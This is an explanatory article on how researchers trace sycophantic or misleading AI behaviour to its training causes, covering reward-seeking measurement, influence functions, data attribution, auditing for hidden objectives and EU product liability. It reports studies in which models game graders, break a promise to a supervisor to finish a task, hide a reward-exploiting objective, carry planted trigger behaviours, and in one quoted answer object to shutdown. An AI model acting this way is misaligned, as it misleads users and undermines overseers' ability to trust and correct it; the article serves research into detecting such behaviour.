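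In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to distinguish these explanations. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores or monitors the model's answers. They started with harmless choices in Python, such as whether to build a list with a for-loop or a list comprehension, which is a more compact expression.

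Simply teaching the model that graders reward comprehensions wouldn't settle the matter. If it then wrote more of them, it might be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The new information might also just have made comprehensions more prominent. The researchers therefore set the grader against the user. They fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on about 9,200 invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders preferred comprehensions and users preferred for-loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

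gap = comprehension rate when graders prefer them − comprehension rate when users prefer them.

A fixed habit would give both copies the same rate, so the gap would be about zero. The gap would be negative if the model follows users and positive if it follows graders.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the researchers set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When they set these three against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular.

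They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The documents for one copy said that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the documents for the other copy said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Graders reward finishing the task | Graders reward honesty |
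|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the documents said that graders reward honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one. A tester who saw only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The researchers tested the method on separate models trained to favour graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it usually identified the right bias. However, the model trained to favour users leaned slightly towards graders in three of four tests. The main results come from a single training run and short tasks, and the released o3 also had safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product. A gap near zero would also be ambiguous, because the invented documents might not have changed the model's beliefs.

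The same approach could help explain why assistants agree with false claims. One of the researchers agreed, in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, that the approach could be used to study sycophancy, but said the team had not explored such uses much.

### Changing a cause without finding a line

Even when the cause of misleading behaviour is spread over many examples and weights, a developer can change a reward, rebalance a dataset or add better demonstrations, then measure whether misleading answers become less common. OpenAI didn't need to find the weights behind the goblin behaviour before removing the Nerdy reward. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code, and didn't need to know which weights had changed.

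The computation inside a model can also be more concentrated than the training influences that produced it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that pushed each copy towards misaligned answers. Of 368 candidate heads, three of the top five were the same in all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output.

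| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, and a good deal of misalignment remained. But the five heads clearly had more influence than an arbitrary selection, so the behaviour isn't spread evenly over the model's billions of weights. A developer who found these heads still wouldn't know which training examples to remove.

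An intervention can also reduce a behaviour without removing its cause. Højmark and colleagues warn that when a model is reward-seeking, training it not to misbehave may only teach it what the grader checks. Instructions can leave the cause in place too. OpenAI published a command for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free" by starting Codex without its goblin instruction.

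## How researchers trace a behaviour to its causes

The surest way to find out whether some training data caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without them and test it. Everything else should stay the same, including the starting weights and the order of the remaining data. Researchers also need a comparison run that leaves out the same amount of randomly chosen data, because training on less data can change a model whatever the data contain. Suppose a model endorses the Great Wall story 30% of the time. That rate falls to 20% after retraining without 5,000 suspect preference pairs, and to 27% after retraining without 5,000 random pairs. Only 7 points of the 10-point drop are then due to which pairs were removed.

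Retraining a model without each example in turn would take far too long. OLMo 2, an open model, was trained on 378,341 preference pairs. If each training run took an hour on one machine, leaving out one pair at a time would take 43 years. It would also miss any cause that many similar examples share. Researchers therefore remove groups of examples, but they can't try every possible group. They first rank the examples with a faster method, which identifies only possible causes, and then test the top-ranked examples by retraining without them.

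### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate what would happen if a training set contained one more copy of an example z, or one fewer. Let f measure a behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model endorses the Great Wall story, and let L(z) be the model's loss on z. The influence of z on f is

−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) gives how much the loss on z changes with each weight, and ∇f does the same for the behaviour. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse gives more importance to weight changes that barely raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights to reduce the loss. With N training examples, adding a copy of z changes f by about 1/N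 times z's influence, and removing z changes f by the same amount in the opposite direction.

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, so nobody can compute the formula exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. The study also left out the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the pre-training text.

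The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, but large models have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the result only as an estimate of how the finished model would respond to extra weight on z while staying close to its present weights and outputs. They checked their approximation against that quantity, not against real retraining. They expect it to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

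Researchers found that many training sequences contributed to each answer they studied. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Single sequences rarely raised an answer's log-probability by more than 0.1, which would make the answer about 10% more likely. In the eight cases they plotted, no single sequence raised it by more than 1.

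The kind of training text that most influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. In one answer, an assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences merely shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they shared the answer's theme. The top sequence was a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer called Hal. The next, which a keyword search would probably have missed, described a man close to death in a desert.

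This study covered only pre-trained models, so it can suggest how an answer became one the model might give, but not why later training led an assistant to give that answer rather than another.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran the retraining test that would have cost too much with larger models. They studied 15 points of English grammar, using models with about 67 million parameters trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each point, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and trained again from the same starting weights.

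Removing the sentences for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This happened for all 15 points of grammar in all five models tested, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Accuracy on the targeted point fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but accuracy on the others fell by only 0.3.

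Removing 60,000 sentences with similar vocabulary did less harm than removing the influential sentences, so similar vocabulary alone doesn't explain their influence. Removing sentences that contained the construction itself also did less harm in the five cases where Dai and colleagues had enough examples to compare. If misleading answers have similar origins, the documents that mention the Great Wall may not be the ones that matter most. But these results concern grammar in tiny models, and the comparisons still required about 250 training runs.

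*Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on small models, warns that influence estimates are also sensitive to randomness in the training run. It found that interactions between examples played a considerable role, even for behaviours chosen because they seemed likely to depend on particular examples. A method that scores one example at a time can miss these interactions.

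*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) is more directly relevant to sycophancy. Researchers reversed some preference labels to imitate a labeller who favours long or sycophantic answers, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Influence scores identified the biased labels better than any of the methods they were compared with. However, the researchers had planted the bias themselves, and they measured influence on a carefully designed set of unbiased judgements. A developer without such judgements would struggle to do the same.

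### From a behaviour to mislabelled preference pairs

Another approach compares the model's internal activity on training examples with its activity when it shows the behaviour. This takes less computation than using gradients. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used it to trace a fault in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It almost never did so before DPO, and even afterwards it usually refused the same requests without the added instruction.

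The researchers found this fault without looking for it. They sampled real users' prompts and random preference pairs, then grouped them by how closely the change in the model's answer to each prompt matched the difference between the two answers in each pair. Some groups reflected greater use of bold text or longer replies to greetings. Another contained harmful requests that the model had begun to comply with, and preference pairs that favoured complying.

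To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri went through these steps:

1. They created 150 prompts that brought out the fault. For each one, they passed a harmful answer and a harmless one through the checkpoint from before DPO, averaged the internal activity over each answer and subtracted the second average from the first. The mean of the 150 differences is a direction b, which represents the change in behaviour.
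2. For each preference pair, they passed both answers through the same checkpoint and subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from that for the preferred one. This gives a direction d, which represents what the pair encourages.
3. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, (b · d) / (|b| · |d|). It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
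4. They removed the highest-ranked pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one.
5. They repeated DPO from the same checkpoint with the altered data, then tested the new model on 120 other prompts, with 100 answers to each.

They also checked that b was connected with the behaviour. Adding b to the internal activity of the model from before DPO raised compliance on the relevant prompts from 0% to 29%.

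The highest-ranked pairs were clearly faulty, because the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. The dataset's creators had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o, rather than people, to grade them against a rubric. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred one.

The original model gave harmful answers to 7.63% of the test prompts. The table shows this rate after changes to 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and the cost of ranking the whole dataset.

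| How they chose the pairs | Ranking cost | After removing them | After switching their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | $30 | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Gradients | $320 | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| AI judge of toxicity | $500 | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| At random | – | 6.67% | 4.96% |

When the pairs were ranked by internal activity, removing pairs cut the behaviour by 63% and switching them cut it by 78%. But switching random pairs also cut it by 35%, perhaps because switching 30,000 pairs weakens the effect of DPO as a whole. Switching also lowered scores on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, however the pairs were chosen. Removing pairs did not lower the scores.

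Internal activity was the cheapest method to run but not always the best. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, choosing them by gradients or with the AI judge led to fewer harmful answers than choosing them by internal activity. Some of the differences may be due to chance in training. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave harmful-answer rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, and the paper's margins of error reflect the choice of test prompts, not the variation between training runs.

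They also tried removing every pair with an answer from any of the four language models most over-represented near the top of a ranking. The best version cut the behaviour by 85%, to 1.17%. This approach was less targeted, since those four models had written the preferred answer in about a quarter of all the pairs.

The study examined a failure to refuse, so it applies only indirectly to misleading answers. A developer could build a similar direction from answers that endorse a user's false belief and answers that correct it. But agreeing with a user is often right, unlike complying with a dangerous request, so the ranking might also put good examples near the top.

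### Correlation and intervention

Other methods of ranking training data differ in how much their tests show about causes. One such method, representation gradient tracing, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives each example a two-part signature. The first part is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, which summarises the input. The second is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which indicates how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely. An example ranks highly if its signature resembles that of the unwanted answer.

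To test the method, Li and colleagues mixed a small set of harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data. With Llama-3-8B, the method's 100 highest-ranked examples were all planted, compared with about 45 for the best older method. In another test, the planted examples taught the model to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The top 100 were again all planted, compared with about five for the older methods. The method can also highlight the words that contribute most to an example's score.

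In these tests, the intervention of adding the planted examples raised the triggered behaviour from 0% to 99.5%, so the examples as a group caused it. The ranking of individual examples, however, is based on similarity, which is a correlation. Planted examples also differ sharply from the rest of the data, so they are easier to find than an ordinary-looking demonstration that makes a model slightly more agreeable.

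Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers choose the trait in advance, unlike in the search that uncovered OLMo 2's fault. As Xiao and Aranguri summarise the main result, the more strongly training data align with such a direction, the more fine-tuning tends to shift the trait. This is a correlation, but Chen and colleagues also intervened in two ways. They added or subtracted the directions inside the model, which strengthened or weakened the traits, and they fine-tuned models on conversations that scored high or low on these directions. The second test bears more directly on training data. It shows that a selected set of conversations can produce a trait, but it does not show that removing the set from a full training run would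 prevent the trait.

A direction that separates two kinds of answer may have little effect on what a model writes. Yang and colleagues found that strengthening their sycophancy direction raised SmolLM3's average sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100 on 20 test prompts, but raised OLMo 3's score only from 27 to 28. A direction may also fail to carry over from one model to another, as happened with the probe Wen and colleagues adapted to look for flawed programs.

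### When removing the suspects makes no difference

Retraining can also show that a plausible list of suspected causes is wrong, or at least incomplete. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours that OLMo 3 shows after supervised fine-tuning. These included using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning towards liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. To save time, they trained a small LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original data.

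Researchers ranked the training examples with an AI judge, a probe, internal activity and EK-FAC, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most of the habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", but removing the top 10% didn't change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Deleting every bold marker from the training examples also didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

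The ranking methods had some use. Rosser and Lee also tested them on a training mixture that caused emergent misalignment, made up of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
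| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The same methods removed a behaviour that came from one distinct group of examples, but mostly failed to remove an assistant's general habits. The exception was refusal, which became less common when the researchers removed the highest-ranked examples and returned when they added such examples to the training of a model otherwise trained only on programming problems.

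Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned several kinds of assistant character before fine-tuning, each with its own set of habits, and that fine-tuning brings out a whole set at once. Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the habits, though some were weaker, which supports this explanation. Another possibility is that every example contributes a little, so removing any small group of them would have little effect.

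This work was exploratory and used a scaled-down imitation of the real training process, so a full run might give different results. But the findings matter for sycophancy, which is closely related to validating feelings, and they fit the high sycophancy scores that Yang and colleagues measured before preference training. If a model already acts as an agreeable assistant when a training stage begins, deleting examples from that stage may reduce sycophancy less than adding examples of an assistant that disagrees.

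### An audit with a known answer

Researchers usually can't check their explanation of a model's behaviour against the true cause. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic got round this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) by deliberately training a model to do whatever it believed reward models favour, even if users would not want it.

Researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model then exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned more than the specific exploits it was trained on. The researchers also trained it not to reveal, when asked, that its objective was to exploit these errors.

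Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained or what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders to look for relevant features in the model's internal activity, searched the training data, and wrote prompts to bring out unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

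The result suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked it, which is too few to show how much. The test also made searching the training data unusually effective, because the data included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. A team that found them had most of the explanation. A sycophantic assistant's training data would contain many slightly biased choices instead of documents like these.

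A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), uses 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including excessive deference to users, and trained it to deny the behaviour. They then had an AI agent investigate each model with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under test. Tools for examining a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but less than tests of those tools on their own had suggested. Outsiders may therefore be able to learn a good deal from prompts alone, at least about what a model does.

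### What outsiders can establish

Users, journalists and courts rarely have a commercial model's weights or data. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward because it had the scores from its own training run. Outsiders can compare checkpoints only when a developer releases them, but they can run controlled tests of a model's behaviour without them.

Suppose a tester asks an assistant 500 factual questions, first neutrally and then with the user stating a false belief, and keeps everything else the same. If the assistant answers 90% correctly the first time and 65% the second, the stated belief caused the 25-point drop. Repeating the test with true beliefs would show whether the assistant follows users whether they are right or wrong, or gets distracted by any opinion. If the developer lets customers write their own system prompt, the tester can also vary the instructions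 in it.

A test of a commercial assistant's answers can show that it misleads users, how often and under what conditions. It can't show whether the cause was a biased reward or biased demonstrations, because both could produce the same answers. An outsider could train an open model with each and see which method reproduces the pattern, but that would only show what could have happened in the commercial model. Testers need to record the date and settings of each test.

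For some legal claims, evidence of how a model behaves may be enough to make its developer disclose more evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

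The directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A false belief about the Great Wall would not qualify, and neither would a purely financial loss from bad investment advice. If an assistant misled someone into taking a dangerous dose of medicine, the resulting injury would be a kind of harm the directive covers. But according to the preamble, information is not itself a product, so a developer might argue that the harm came from the content of an answer and not from a defect in the software.

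The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once the injured person has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include training records and internal test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

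The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical or scientific complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

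The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. But the claimant doesn't have to identify the preference pairs or the reward that led the assistant to give the dangerous answer, because liability under the directive depends on whether the product was unsafe and whether that caused the harm.
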